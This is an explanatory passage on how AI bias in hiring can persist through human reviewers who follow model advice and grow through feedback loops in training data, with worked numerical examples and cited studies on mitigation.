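Employers often leave the final decision to a person, but that person may adopt the model's bias. In an experiment by Kyra Wilson and others, 528 people screened CVs with advice from a simulated AI that preferred some races. Kitahara and Yamaguchi report that participants followed the advice up to 90 percent of the time, even when the bias was moderate.

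Such choices can become training data for the next model. Suppose a model recommends 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 equally qualified applicants from group B. A recruiter who would have chosen 50 from each follows the model in nine cases out of ten and decides independently in the tenth. The recruiter then chooses 59 from A and 41 from B, so the gap shrinks only from 20 points to 18. If the company trains a new model to imitate these choices, and the recruiter follows it equally often, the gap is still about 16 points after the second round. Human review reduces the bias slowly, and the bias that remains appears in the records as human judgement.

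The experiment covered only the first part of this loop. The 90 percent figure also includes choices people would have made without advice, so the model's influence was smaller. But a recruiter who shared the model's preference would not reduce the gap at all.

The second loop involves the text used to train models. Chen and Xiao cite evidence from Xu and others that models prefer CVs written by AI, which gives applicants a reason to have a model rewrite theirs. As models write more CVs, job adverts and assessments, more of the text that developers collect for training will be written by models. If each model slightly exaggerates the patterns in its training data, those patterns can get stronger from one generation to the next.

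Bias could grow as new models learn from text written by earlier ones. Suppose 70 percent of engineers in human writing are men, and every model raises that share 10 points above the share in its training text. In the first model's writing, 80 percent of engineers are men. If half of each later model's training text comes from the previous model and half from people, the second model learns from text in which the share is 75 percent and raises it to 85. The third reaches 87.5 percent, and the share eventually levels off at 90. If each later model learned only from the previous model's text, the share would reach 100 percent by the third model. The evidence for this loop in hiring is still indirect, and the loop could also reduce bias if models wrote more balanced text than people do.

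Developers already use model-written text to reduce bias. Raj and colleagues had one model write examples of corrected stereotypes and trained other models on them, but this training alone brought only small and inconsistent improvements. Bone and colleagues warn that many developers use the same public datasets for post-training, so one flaw can reach models from several companies. They recommend that firms create their own data, so that an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects has a better chance with another.
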